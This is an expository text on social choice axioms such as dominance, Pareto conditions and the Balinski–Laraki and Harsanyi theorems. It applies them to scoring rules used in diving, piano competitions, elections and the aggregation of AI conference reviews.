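| *a* | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

Here *b* wins, although *a* strictly permuted-dominates it by 9, 2, 1 to 3, 2, 1. The rule still has a serious defense. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from preferences over lotteries and assume strong Pareto, table anonymity and several conditions on which information may affect the ranking. They prove that, with enough possible alternatives, a sum of preferences rescaled in this way is the only rule that satisfies all their axioms.

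The rule can violate dominance because the comparison of *a* and *b* depends on the other alternatives in the table. Suppose we add a third alternative with the scores 9, 10, 10. Evaluators 2 and 3 now have much wider score ranges, so their one-point preferences for *b* shrink to 1/9 and 1/8. The sum for *a* is still 1, but the sum for *b* is about 0.24, so *a* moves ahead.

If a rule compares every pair of alternatives and uses only their two lists of scores, table anonymity implies that exchanging two scores within a list makes no difference. Suppose that *x* has the scores (2, 4), *y* has (4, 2), and *x* ranks higher. Exchanging the two evaluators gives *x* the scores (4, 2) and *y* the scores (2, 4), and by table anonymity *x* still ranks higher. This contradicts the first ranking, which put (2, 4) above (4, 2). The same argument rules out *y* ranking higher, so the two tie. Any reordering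 of a finite list is a series of such exchanges, so transitivity gives row anonymity.

D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this without assuming that only the lists matter. They assume at least three alternatives, strong Pareto with the extra clause, and independence, which says that the ranking of two alternatives depends only on the scores of those two. Because alternatives with identical scores tie, a third alternative with the same scores can replace either of the original two, so the comparison can't depend on which alternative has which list. Together with the proof in the previous section, their result implies that a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, independence and table anonymity must also satisfy strict dominance.

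This limits how someone can reject the strict-dominance axiom. Someone who thinks scores from different reviewers aren't comparable, but wants to treat reviewers alike and respect strong Pareto, has to give up either independence, which rescaling violates, or a complete and transitive ranking.

Noothigattu and colleagues also mention a weaker version of their axiom that doesn't need row anonymity. Suppose the reviews of papers *a* and *b* are symmetric, so that exchanging the papers and relabeling some of the reviewers leaves the table unchanged. If *b*'s scores fall, *a*'s aggregate must be at least as high as *b*'s. For example, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 2, 0 are symmetric, so if the second list falls to 0, 1, 0, it must not rank higher than the first. A rule that violates this condition is hard to defend by citing differences between reviewers' scales, because the original two lists tie under any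 rule that treats all papers alike and all reviewers alike.

### Balinski and Laraki's theorem

Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two candidates that satisfies a short list of conditions. Balinski and Laraki extend May's conditions to any number of candidates and replace the voters' comparisons with grades. Their conditions are:

- Voters may give any combination of grades.
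- Exchanging the voters' names makes no difference (table anonymity).
- Exchanging the candidates' names exchanges their places in the ranking (neutrality).
- If A is ahead of B or tied with B, and a voter raises A's grade, A is then strictly ahead (monotonicity).
- The method compares every pair of candidates, and the ranking is transitive.
- Adding or removing other candidates doesn't change how A and B compare.

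Infinitely many methods satisfy these conditions, including their own majority judgment and any method that adds up points for the grades, with more points for better grades. They prove that every such method depends only on how many of each grade a candidate has, and ranks one candidate above another whenever the first candidate's grades strictly dominate the second's.

The first of the proof's two parts adds a candidate A′ with the same grades as A, but with two voters' grades swapped. If A ranked above A′, exchanging those two voters would swap the two candidates' lists of grades but leave A ranked above A′, which contradicts neutrality. So A and A′ tie. Repeating the exchange, with another added candidate each time, shows that A ties with every candidate who has the same grades in another order.

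Now suppose A's sorted grades strictly dominate B's. Start with a copy of B's sorted grades, which ties with B, and raise the grades one place at a time until they match A's. Every time a grade rises, monotonicity puts the new list strictly above the old one. By transitivity, A ranks above B.

The conclusion is strict because the monotonicity condition is strict. If monotonicity required only that A not fall behind, the same proof would give only weak dominance. Ranking papers by their median scores violates the strict condition, because two tied papers can remain tied after one of them receives a higher score. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for comparing sorted grades, but it won't persuade someone who accepts the median's ties.

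Methods that depend only on the number of each grade can also compare results from different groups of people. Balinski and Laraki cite Harris polls that asked Americans to rate President Obama's work on the economy:

| | Excellent | Pretty good or better | Only fair or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 13% | 47% | 77% |
| March 2011 | 5% | 33% | 62% |
| March 2013 | 6% | 33% | 59% |

The ratings from 2009 dominate those from both later years. Neither 2011 nor 2013 dominates the other, because 2013 has more ratings of "Excellent" and 2011 has more ratings of "Only fair" or better. The Pareto axioms would apply to these comparisons only if the same people had answered each time.

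### Efficient alternatives that are still dominated

The strict-dominance axiom excludes more winners than Pareto efficiency does, because it rules out any alternative that another strictly permuted-dominates, and some of those alternatives are efficient. In the example with three reviewers, both papers are efficient, since each is someone's favorite, but the paper with scores 2, 3, 9 strictly permuted-dominates the one with scores 3, 1, 4.

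Saposnik's 1983 article on income distributions explains when the two standards coincide. A distribution that no other attainable distribution rank-dominates is always Pareto optimal, because any distribution that is better for one person and no worse for the others would also rank-dominate it. The converse holds if and only if the set of attainable distributions meets a symmetry condition that Saposnik calls "equal opportunity".

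Suppose the set of attainable distributions is symmetric, meaning that if a distribution is attainable, so is every rearrangement of it among the same people. If an attainable distribution *c* rank-dominates *a*, some rearrangement of *c* gives everyone at least as much as *a* does and someone more. That rearrangement is also attainable, so *a* isn't Pareto optimal. Saposnik notes that the symmetry condition holds if total income doesn't depend on how people divide it.

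A conference can't rely on this symmetry. If one paper receives scores of 2, 3 and 9 from its reviewers, there will usually be no other paper with scores of 3, 2 and 9. Checking papers for Pareto efficiency will therefore often leave some that permuted dominance would exclude.

Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, shows that rank dominance implies Pareto dominance if people are behind a veil of ignorance, unsure of their own positions, and maximize expected utility. Reviewers know which scores they gave, so this result supports permuted dominance only for someone who thinks reviewers should set that knowledge aside.

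### Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto conditions have much stronger consequences if the alternatives include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two papers. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every individual and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, a Pareto condition forces the group's utility to be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *wₙuₙ*(*x*) + *c*

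Here *uᵢ* is individual *i*'s utility, *wᵢ* is their weight and *c* is a constant. If the group must be indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. For the group and for each individual, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. A function of the list that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

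Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, sets out what each Pareto condition adds:

| Condition | Weights |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent, so is the group | Any sign |
| If everyone considers *x* at least as good as *y*, so does the group | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto, with the extra clause | All positive |

Positive weights needn't be equal. As Peitler and Schlag point out, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. A mean that counts Evaluator 1 twice has positive weights but violates weak dominance.

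The median isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it doesn't treat lotteries the way expected utility theory requires. Suppose three reviewers give one paper 0, 0, 9 and another 0, 9, 0. Both medians are 0. If each reviewer values a coin toss between the papers at the average of their two scores, the toss gets 0, 4.5, 4.5, and its median is 4.5. A committee that used the median would therefore rate the toss much higher than either paper. This is odd, but it matters only to a committee that has to evaluate lotteries.

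The theorem doesn't depend on the Pareto conditions holding exactly. Nascimento allows the group to violate the second condition in the table by up to ε, so the group's utility for *x* may be that much lower than for *y* even though everyone considers *x* at least as good. The group's utility is then within ε/2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights, plus a constant. For example, if the group's utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.05. Relaxing strong Pareto by ε in the same way doesn't guarantee that all the weights are positive.

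Harsanyi also assumed that everyone can compare every pair of lotteries. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) let each person have several utility functions and reserve judgment when these disagree. If some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare them, the usual Pareto condition doesn't apply, although nobody considers B at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura propose that the group must not consider B at least as good as A either. If there is at least one pair of outcomes that all the utility functions rank the same way, this condition holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each person, the group's set of utility functions includes a weighted sum of the chosen ones, up to a constant. The group therefore can't settle a disagreement by ignoring some of the utility functions that a hesitant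 member considers plausible.

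## Checking common scoring rules against the axioms

Most aggregation rules calculate an alternative's aggregate from its own scores alone. A rule of this kind satisfies the strict-dominance axiom if it passes two steps for every possible list of scores:

1. *Raise one score.* The aggregate must rise.
2. *Shuffle the scores among the evaluators.* The aggregate must stay the same.

As in the proof of Balinski and Laraki's theorem, if *a* permuted-dominates *b*, we can turn *b*'s scores into *a*'s by shuffling them and then raising them one at a time. A rule therefore satisfies the axiom if shuffling the scores never changes the combined score and raising any one of them always increases it. A rule that lacks either property violates the axiom, because a list with one score raised strictly dominates the original, and a shuffled list and the original dominate each other.

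A rule that fails part of the check may still satisfy a weaker axiom:

| Behavior of the rule | Axiom it satisfies |
|---|---|
| Raising every score at once always raises the aggregate | Weak Pareto |
| Raising one score always raises the aggregate | Strong Pareto |
| Raising one score never lowers the aggregate, and shuffling doesn't change it | Weak dominance |
| Raising one score always raises the aggregate, and shuffling doesn't change it | Strict dominance |

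### Means, points and products

The mean passes both steps. With *n* evaluators, raising one score by *d* raises the mean by *d*/*n*, and reordering the scores doesn't change their sum. The jury of the Busoni Competition (2025), an international piano competition, agreed to use the plain mean, including the highest and lowest scores.

Rules that give points for grades also pass, as long as better grades earn more points. Danish schools attach the numbers 12, 10, 7, 4, 2, 0 and −3 to their seven grades. Balinski and Laraki explain that the uneven gaps are meant to make each point worth the same everywhere on the scale, because otherwise an average has no clear meaning. On this scale, a student with the highest and lowest grades averages 4.5, ahead of a student who gets the middle grade twice and averages 4. If the grades were worth 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points instead, the two students would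 tie. Both scales satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms can't show whether the uneven gaps work as intended.

Multiplying the scores is another option. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, use a product-based rule because an average can improve while one party loses heavily. Two of their axioms, Pareto monotonicity and symmetry, resemble the two steps of the check. A simple product passes both steps if every score is positive. If evaluators can give a 0, it fails the first step, because raising another evaluator's score from 5 to 9 leaves the product at 0.

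### Rules that limit extreme scores

Like the median, the minimum satisfies only weak dominance and weak Pareto. Raising one score never lowers the minimum but can leave it unchanged, as when 3, 6, 9 becomes 3, 6, 10. Raising every score always raises the minimum.

Diving competitions use a compromise between the mean and the median. Under the *Competition Regulations* (2024) of World Aquatics, the international federation for water sports, seven judges mark each dive from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Officials cancel the two highest and two lowest marks, add the other three, and multiply the total by the dive's degree of difficulty.

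This still appears to be the rule. World Aquatics' *Diving World Cup Additional Rules and Regulations 2026* (2026) provides for seven judges in individual events and refers to the main regulations for scoring. *New Competition Regulations* (2026), the federation's summary of its February 2026 amendments, mentions no change to how officials cancel and add marks, but it isn't exhaustive. The next changes to the diving rules take effect around 1 January 2027, according to the federation's *Rule Change Proposal Form 2026* (2026).

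Here are two dives with a difficulty of 3.0:

| | J1 | J2 | J3 | J4 | J5 | J6 | J7 | Middle three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dive | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| Second dive | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 67.5 |

Four of the seven judges prefer the second dive and nobody prefers the first, but the dives tie. The rule therefore violates strong Pareto and strict dominance. It adds the marks in three fixed places of the sorted list, so it satisfies weak dominance and weak Pareto for the same reason as the median.

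The comparison makes sense only for dives of equal difficulty, because the competition rewards difficulty but the regulations require judges to ignore it. Three marks of 7 for a dive with a difficulty of 2.5 are worth 52.5 points, while three marks of 7.5 at a difficulty of 2.0 are worth 45.

We can also limit outliers by moving them closer to the other scores, which we can call *clipping*. Suppose a rule moves every score that is more than *c* points from the mean to exactly *c* points from it, then averages the results. With *c* = 2, the scores 3, 7, 7 and 7 have a mean of 6, so the 3 becomes a 4 and the aggregate is 6.25. If the first evaluator gives 3.4 instead of 3, the mean is 6.1, the clipped score is 4.1, and the aggregate rises to 6.275.

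This rule always passes the first step. A clipped score is the median of the original score and two limits, the mean minus *c* and the mean plus *c*. Raising an evaluator's score raises all three numbers, so that evaluator's clipped score rises. For every other evaluator, the original score stays the same and the two limits rise, so the clipped score can't fall. The order of the scores also doesn't affect the result, so the rule satisfies all four axioms. It still reduces the influence of outliers. In the example, raising the lowest score by 0.4 raised the clipped mean by only 0.025, while it would have raised the ordinary mean by 0.1.

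The International Chopin Piano Competition in Warsaw uses this method. Under its *Rules of the Competition Jury* (2025), jurors give whole-number scores from 1 to 25, and the limit is 3 points from the mean in the first round and 2 points in later rounds. If a pianist's mean in the first round is 14.35, scores of 18 or more become 17.35 and scores of 11 or less become 11.35. The Chopin Competition (2025) published the jurors' original and corrected scores after the event and stated that it had used similar corrections in previous years.

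However, the competition rounds the resulting average to two decimal places, which can hide an improvement. Suppose 16 jurors give a pianist 20 in the first round and a seventeenth gives 10. The clipped mean is 19.7889. If the seventeenth juror gives 11 instead, the clipped mean is 19.7924. Both round to 19.79, so the published scores can violate strict dominance, although a 12 from that juror would raise the result to 19.80.

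The final places also depend on more than one list of scores. The final counts for 35% of a finalist's total and the first round for only 10%, so shuffling scores is harmless only within a round. The jury can also move a finalist regardless of the scores, by one place if two thirds vote for it or by two places if three quarters do.

The *Jury Handbook* (2025) of the Beethoven Competition, a piano competition in Vienna, has a similar rule, but under it a juror can raise a score without changing the mean. If the lowest score is more than 4 points below the next lowest, it becomes exactly 4 points below it, and the highest score has a corresponding limit. With scores of 1, 7, 8 and 8, the 1 becomes a 3 and the mean is 6.5. If the first juror gives 2 instead, that also becomes a 3 and the mean stays the same. The Chopin limits depend on the mean, which every juror's score affects, but here the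 limit on the lowest score depends only on the next lowest. Clipping scores to within *c* points of the *median* would fail in the same way.

Deleting outliers because of their distance from the mean is worse than clipping them. Suppose a rule deletes scores that are more than 2 points from the mean and averages the rest:

| | Scores | Mean | Deleted | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 3, 7, 7, 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
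| Second paper | 4.5, 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 | 6.45 | none | 6.45 |

Every reviewer prefers the second paper, but the first ranks higher. The harshest reviewer's 3 for the first paper is too low to count, while the same reviewer's 4.5 for the second is just high enough and lowers that paper's combined score. The diving rule avoids this problem because officials always cancel the same number of marks.

### Penalties for disagreement

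To mark down papers that divide the reviewers, a committee might subtract the variance from the mean score. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A paper with three scores of 5 has no variance, so it gets 5. A paper with scores of 5.1, 5.1 and 9 has a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 3.38, so it gets 3.02. All three reviewers scored the second paper higher, but the rule ranks it lower, so the rule violates weak Pareto and the other three axioms with it. Subtracting the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, doesn't fix this example, since the second paper would get 4.56, still less than 5.

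If a score is *k* points above the mean, raising it by a small amount *d* raises the mean by *d*/*n* and the variance by about 2*kd*/*n*. When *k* is greater than 0.5, the variance penalty grows faster than the mean, so the combined score falls. This applies to the 9 in the example, which is 2.6 points above the mean.

The same formula is a common way to describe investors who want high returns and dislike risk. If we replace the three reviewers with three equally likely states of the economy, the example describes an investor who turns down an investment that pays more in every state. That choice violates first-order stochastic dominance.

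On a scale from 0 to 10, a rule with a smaller penalty, one twentieth of the variance, always passes both steps because no score can be 10 or more points above the mean. Averaging the square roots of the scores also favors agreement, as it did with 5, 5 against 9, 1, and it passes because the square root always rises with the score.

Another approach is to use agreement only for pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Two of the doctoral applicants graded by the Paris jury had these grades:

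| | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Passable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Student C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither student's grades dominate the other's, because C has more Excellents and B has more grades of Very Good or better. Balinski and Laraki's method, majority judgment, ranks B higher because the jurors agreed more closely about B.

### Standardised scores

To standardise a score, subtract the mean of all the scores that the evaluator gave and divide by their standard deviation. An alternative's aggregate then depends on the other alternatives, so the two-step check no longer applies directly, and we have to compare alternatives within the same table. Suppose that two evaluators score four alternatives:

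| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Standardised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5 | 0.76, −1 | −0.24 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | −0.25, 1 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | −1.52, −1 | −2.52 |
| Fourth | 10 | 6 | 1.02, 1 | 2.02 |

The first alternative's scores are 9 and 5 and the second's are 6 and 5, in descending order, so the first strictly permuted-dominates the second. But the second ranks higher after standardising. Evaluator 2 used only 5s and 6s, so a one-point preference for the second alternative becomes a difference of 2, while evaluator 1's four-point preference for the first becomes a difference of about 1.02.

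Summing standardised scores satisfies strong Pareto, because standardising never changes the order of an evaluator's own scores. If no evaluator scores *b* above *a* and at least one scores *a* above *b*, then *a* must have the higher sum.

Whether the violation of weak dominance is a fault depends on whether we trust the raw or the standardised scores. In the standardised scores, the *second* alternative permuted-dominates the first, because its scores are 1 and −0.25 and the first's are 0.76 and −1. A committee that thinks the difference between Evaluator 2's 5 and 6 is as large as the difference between most people's 3 and 8 should look for dominance in the standardised scores, where the rule respects it. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether Evaluator 2 uses a narrow range or just saw four similar alternatives.

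Standardising, like rescaling each evaluator's scores from 0 to 1, makes the result depend on the other alternatives. Without the third and fourth alternatives, Evaluator 1's scores become 1 and −1, Evaluator 2's become −1 and 1, and the first two alternatives tie. With only two alternatives, an evaluator who prefers one gives it a standardised score of 1 and the other −1, however large the original difference was, so adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote.

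### The domination paradox

Majority rule ranks *a* above *b* if more evaluators prefer *a* to *b* than prefer *b* to *a*. De Swart, in *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, gives an example with five voters:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent | Very good |
| B | Very good | Good | Acceptable | Poor | Reject |

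B wins by 3 to 2. But A's grades from best to worst are Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable and Poor, while B's are Very good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject, so A is one grade higher in every place. Balinski and Laraki call this the *domination paradox*. The first three voters each prefer B by one grade, and the last two each prefer A by four. De Swart also shows that A would win by 3 to 2 if the same two sets of grades were distributed differently among the voters.

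Majority rule satisfies strong Pareto, because if nobody prefers B and somebody prefers A, then A wins the vote. It also satisfies table anonymity and independence, but D'Aspremont and Gevers's result does not require it to satisfy strict dominance as well, because majority rule does not always produce a transitive ranking. For example, if one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

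Balinski and Laraki use a poll from April 2012, just before the French presidential election, to argue that the paradox matters in practice. They selected 737 ballots whose first choices closely matched the official first-round results. The table gives the percentage of these voters who gave each candidate at least a certain grade:

| | Outstanding | Excellent | Very good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
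| François Hollande | 12 | 29 | 45 | 57 | 72 | 86 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 10 | 22 | 38 | 49 | 60 | 68 |

Hollande's grades dominate Sarkozy's at every threshold. Balinski and Laraki construct hypothetical ballots with exactly these grade totals, in which Sarkozy beats Hollande by 59.57% to 26.19% and the remaining voters reject both. In the real election, Hollande won by 51.6% to 48.4%.

The hypothetical ballots are not very plausible either. Everyone who rates Sarkozy outstanding also rates Hollande excellent, even though Sarkozy was the candidate of the right and Hollande of the left. The ballots prove that the totals can't determine who wins a majority vote, but they are poor evidence that majority rule is likely to choose a dominated candidate. Hollande's narrow win is better evidence that majority rule can hide a large difference in grades.

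De Swart reports a similar exercise with a March 2016 poll of 1,787 American voters. Hillary Clinton's ratings dominated Donald Trump's, but when De Swart assumes individual ballots that match the poll's totals, Trump wins by 53% to 31%. De Swart presents this as an explanation of how Trump could win. The explanation doesn't fit the actual election, in which Clinton received more votes nationwide but lost in the Electoral College.

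To estimate roughly how often the paradox occurs, suppose again that all the scores are independent random draws, without ties. Among pairs in which one alternative permuted-dominates the other, majority rule chooses the dominated one in 1 case in 30 with three evaluators and about 1 in 32 with five. Real evaluators' scores aren't independent, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Balinski and Laraki call two candidates *polarized* if the higher a voter grades one, the lower that voter grades the other. Majority rule never puts a dominated candidate ahead in such a pair. Suppose that A's grades dominate B's. Pair the voter who grades A highest with the one who grades A lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Whenever one voter in a pair prefers B, the other prefers A, and any voter left over in the middle doesn't prefer B.

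A majoritarian can reply that the paradox isn't a fault, because pairwise preferences should decide. Three of de Swart's five voters prefer B, and choosing A would overrule them. A dominates only if we match grades from different voters, such as Voter 4's Excellent with Voter 1's Very good, and a majoritarian needn't accept that these grades are comparable. Majority rule between two candidates is also simple, and a voter can't do better than to vote for the candidate they prefer.

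Balinski and Laraki respond by asking, as the political scientist Robert Dahl did, whether a majority that barely cares should be able to overrule a minority that cares a great deal. They also reject the appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, because most elections have no correct answer for the majority to find.

The majoritarian's reply is convincing for elections in which voters use the grades differently or exaggerate them. It is much weaker for a diving panel, because the judges work from written definitions of the marks and their task is to measure the dive. Any panel marks comparable enough to add up can also be tested for permuted dominance.

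### The rules compared

| Rule | Weak dominance | Strict dominance | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean after clipping to within *c* points of the mean, unrounded | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Median | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimum | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sum of the middle three of seven marks | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mean after clipping to within 4 points of the next score | yes | no | yes | no |
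| Product of scores, with zeros possible | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mean of standardised scores | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority rule | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean after deleting scores far from the mean | no | no | no | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | no | no | no |

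## Choosing a loss function for conference reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues arrived at the median while working on a different problem, in conference reviewing. Reviewers usually score a paper on several criteria, such as novelty and technical quality, and then give an overall recommendation. Two reviewers can agree on every criterion and still disagree about the recommendation, because one cares more about novelty and the other about experiments. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this *commensuration bias*, and it makes a paper's chances depend on which reviewers it gets.

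One remedy is to tell reviewers how to combine the criteria. The organizers of AAAI 2013, a large AI conference, tried this because they wanted to accept exciting but imperfect papers. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and the instructions called for a "strong accept" if a paper had a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s. Many reviewers ignored the instructions, and Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a clearly written but dull paper could qualify for a "strong accept".

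### Learning one mapping from the reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues propose to learn from the reviews themselves how the reviewers as a group turn criteria scores into recommendations. Reviewer *i* gives paper *a* a list of criteria scores, *xᵢₐ*, and a recommendation, *yᵢₐ*. The method has four steps:

1. Consider every *monotone* function *f* from criteria scores to recommendations. If one list of criteria scores is at least as high as another on every criterion, a monotone function gives it at least as high a recommendation.
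2. Choose the monotone function whose outputs are closest to the reviewers' actual recommendations, as measured by a loss function.
3. Apply this function to the criteria scores in every review, which gives each review a new recommendation.
4. Combine each paper's new recommendations into one score, for example by taking the median.

The organizers can use the new recommendations instead of the original ones or alongside them.

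The monotonicity condition is itself a weak dominance condition, with the criteria as the evaluators. It uses same-evaluator dominance because an 8 for novelty isn't interchangeable with an 8 for writing. Learning a separate function for each reviewer isn't practical because most reviewers write too few reviews.

Step 2 requires a way to add up errors. The L(*p*,*q*) loss is

L(*p*,*q*) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |*yᵢₐ* − *f*(*xᵢₐ*)|ᵖ )^(*q*/*p*) ]^(1/*q*)

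The inner sum covers the papers that reviewer *i* reviewed, and the outer sum covers the reviewers. So *p* determines how one reviewer's errors combine across papers, and *q* determines how the reviewers' totals combine. Both are at least 1. Either can be infinite, in which case only the largest error or total counts. For example, suppose a function misses Reviewer 1's two recommendations by 3 and 4 points, and Reviewer 2's by 0 and 5:

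| Loss | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(1,1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| L(2,1) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | √(0 + 25) = 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| L(1,2) | 7 | 5 | √(49 + 25) ≈ 8.6 |
| L(2,2) | 5 | 5 | √(25 + 25) ≈ 7.1 |

If *p* and *q* are equal, the loss pools all the errors together, so it makes no difference who wrote which review. A conference can therefore run the method without using reviewers' identities, and outsiders can run it on public reviews.

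When several functions tie for the smallest loss, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared recommendations over all the reviews. Suppose one review has criteria scores of 6 and 7 and an overall recommendation of 5, while another has criteria scores of 5 and 6 and an overall recommendation of 7. No monotone function can match both recommendations, because the first review has higher scores on both criteria. Under L(1,1), the smallest possible loss is 2, which a function achieves by giving both reviews the same recommendation, anywhere from 5 to 7. The tie-breaking rule selects 5. Under L(2,2), both reviews would get a 6.

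### Why only *p* = *q* = 1 satisfies the axioms

Noothigattu and colleagues use their axioms to choose *p* and *q*. They state the axioms under two simplifying assumptions:

- Every reviewer reviews every paper.
- All reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores, so they can disagree only about its recommendation.

Neither assumption is realistic. The method runs without them, but Barceló and colleagues show that its guarantees then fail. Under both assumptions, the learned function gives each paper a single value, which serves as its aggregate score. L(*p*,*q*) aggregation is then a rule for an ordinary score table, so we can check it against the same axioms as the mean or the median.

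Noothigattu and colleagues prove that L(*p*,*q*) aggregation satisfies consensus, the weak-dominance axiom and strategyproofness if and only if *p* = *q* = 1. The rule is then the *lower median*, meaning the median or, for an even number of scores, the lower of the two middle scores.

1. The L(1,1) loss is the sum of all the distances between recommendations and aggregates. We can group these distances by paper and look for the best aggregate for each paper separately.
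2. If more of a paper's scores are above the aggregate than below it, raising the aggregate slightly reduces the total distance. If more are below, lowering it does. So the total is smallest at the median or, with an even number of reviewers, anywhere between the two middle scores.
3. The tie-breaking rule prefers small squares, so it selects the lower of the two middle scores.
4. The result is monotone. If one paper's criteria scores are at least as high as another's, every reviewer recommends it at least as highly, because each reviewer's own mapping is monotone. Its lower median is therefore at least as high too.

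The third step works only if no score is negative, although Noothigattu and colleagues allow any real number. If the two middle scores were −4 and −2, the rule would select −2, the higher one. Conferences can avoid the problem by using a scale that starts at 0 or 1.

The lower median satisfies the three axioms for the reasons given in earlier sections. To prove that no other choice does, Noothigattu and colleagues divide the remaining values of *p* and *q* into three groups:

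| Choice of *p* and *q* | Axiom violated | Example | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* > 1 | Strategyproofness | One paper gets 1 and 0 | 0.5, or 1 if the first reviewer reports 2 instead of 1 |
| *q* = 1, *p* infinite | Consensus | One paper gets 0 and 2, another gets 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| *q* = 1, *p* between 1 and infinity | Weak dominance | One paper gets 2, 0, 0, another gets 0, 1, 0 | About 0.25 and 0.30 if *p* = 2 |

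In the second example, giving both papers a 1 would also minimize the loss and satisfy consensus, but the tie-breaking rule selects the smaller numbers. Noothigattu and colleagues note that other common ways to break the tie also cause violations.

The theorem covers only rules in the L(*p*,*q*) family. Other rules, such as the earlier example that takes the median of two evaluators' scores and a fixed 2.5, can satisfy the same three axioms. So the axioms single out the median only for someone who has already decided to minimize an L(*p*,*q*) loss.

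### A dominating paper with a lower aggregate

Noothigattu and colleagues consider the violation of weak dominance their most counterintuitive result. The loss functions in that group look reasonable, and nothing in the formula suggests that a paper could lose by having better scores. Their example for L(2,1) has three reviewers:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | L(2,1) aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
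| First paper | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first paper strictly permuted-dominates the second, since its sorted scores are 2, 0, 0 and the second's are 1, 0, 0. But the second paper has the higher aggregate. (Each paper is better on one of the criteria, so monotonicity doesn't determine which should rank higher.)

To see where these numbers come from, we can plot each reviewer as a point on a graph, with the first paper's score on the horizontal axis and the second paper's on the vertical axis. The reviewers are at (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the two papers' aggregate scores give a fourth point. With *p* = 2, each reviewer's loss is the straight-line distance from their point to the aggregate point. With *q* = 1, the total loss is the sum of the three distances. The point that minimizes this sum is the *Fermat point* of the triangle formed by the reviewers'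 points.

| Aggregate point | Distance to Reviewer 1 | Distance to Reviewer 2 | Distance to Reviewer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.30, 0.25) | 1.72 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 2.92 |
| (0.25, 0.30) | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 2.91 |

Swapping the two aggregates would satisfy the axiom, but the total distance would be slightly larger.

Moving the aggregate point a small step directly toward a reviewer reduces its distance from that reviewer by the length of the step, however far away the reviewer is. We can therefore think of the three reviewers as pulling on the point with equal force in different directions, and the Fermat point is where the pulls balance.

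Suppose first that Reviewer 1 gives the first paper a 1 instead of a 2. The triangle is then symmetric, and the Fermat point is about (0.21, 0.21). Reviewer 1, at (1, 0), pulls this point mostly right but also slightly down. If Reviewer 1 moves to (2, 0), the rightward part of the pull at the same point grows only from 0.97 to 0.99, while the downward part shrinks from 0.26 to 0.12. Reviewer 1's higher score for the first paper mainly weakens their downward pull on the second paper's score, so the Fermat point moves up more than it moves right.

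More extreme scores make the violation worse. If Reviewer 1 gives the first paper a 10, the aggregates are about 0.29 and 0.45. Noothigattu and colleagues' formulas imply that the first aggregate never exceeds about 0.29, however high this score is, while the second approaches 0.5 as the score rises. With a 10, the mean would put the first paper ahead by 3.33 to 0.33, and the median would give both papers 0.

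### The IJCAI 2017 study

Noothigattu and colleagues applied L(1,1) aggregation to reviews from IJCAI 2017, another large AI conference. In their data, 1,725 reviewers wrote 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers. The reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The conference accepted 649 of the papers, or 27.27%.

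They learned one mapping from all the reviews, applied it to each review's criteria scores, and took the median of each paper's new recommendations. When there were two middle values, they averaged them, although the theorem supports using the lower one. They then selected the top 27.27% of papers, 79.2% of which the conference had accepted. The method would therefore have replaced about 135 of the 649 accepted papers with rejected ones.

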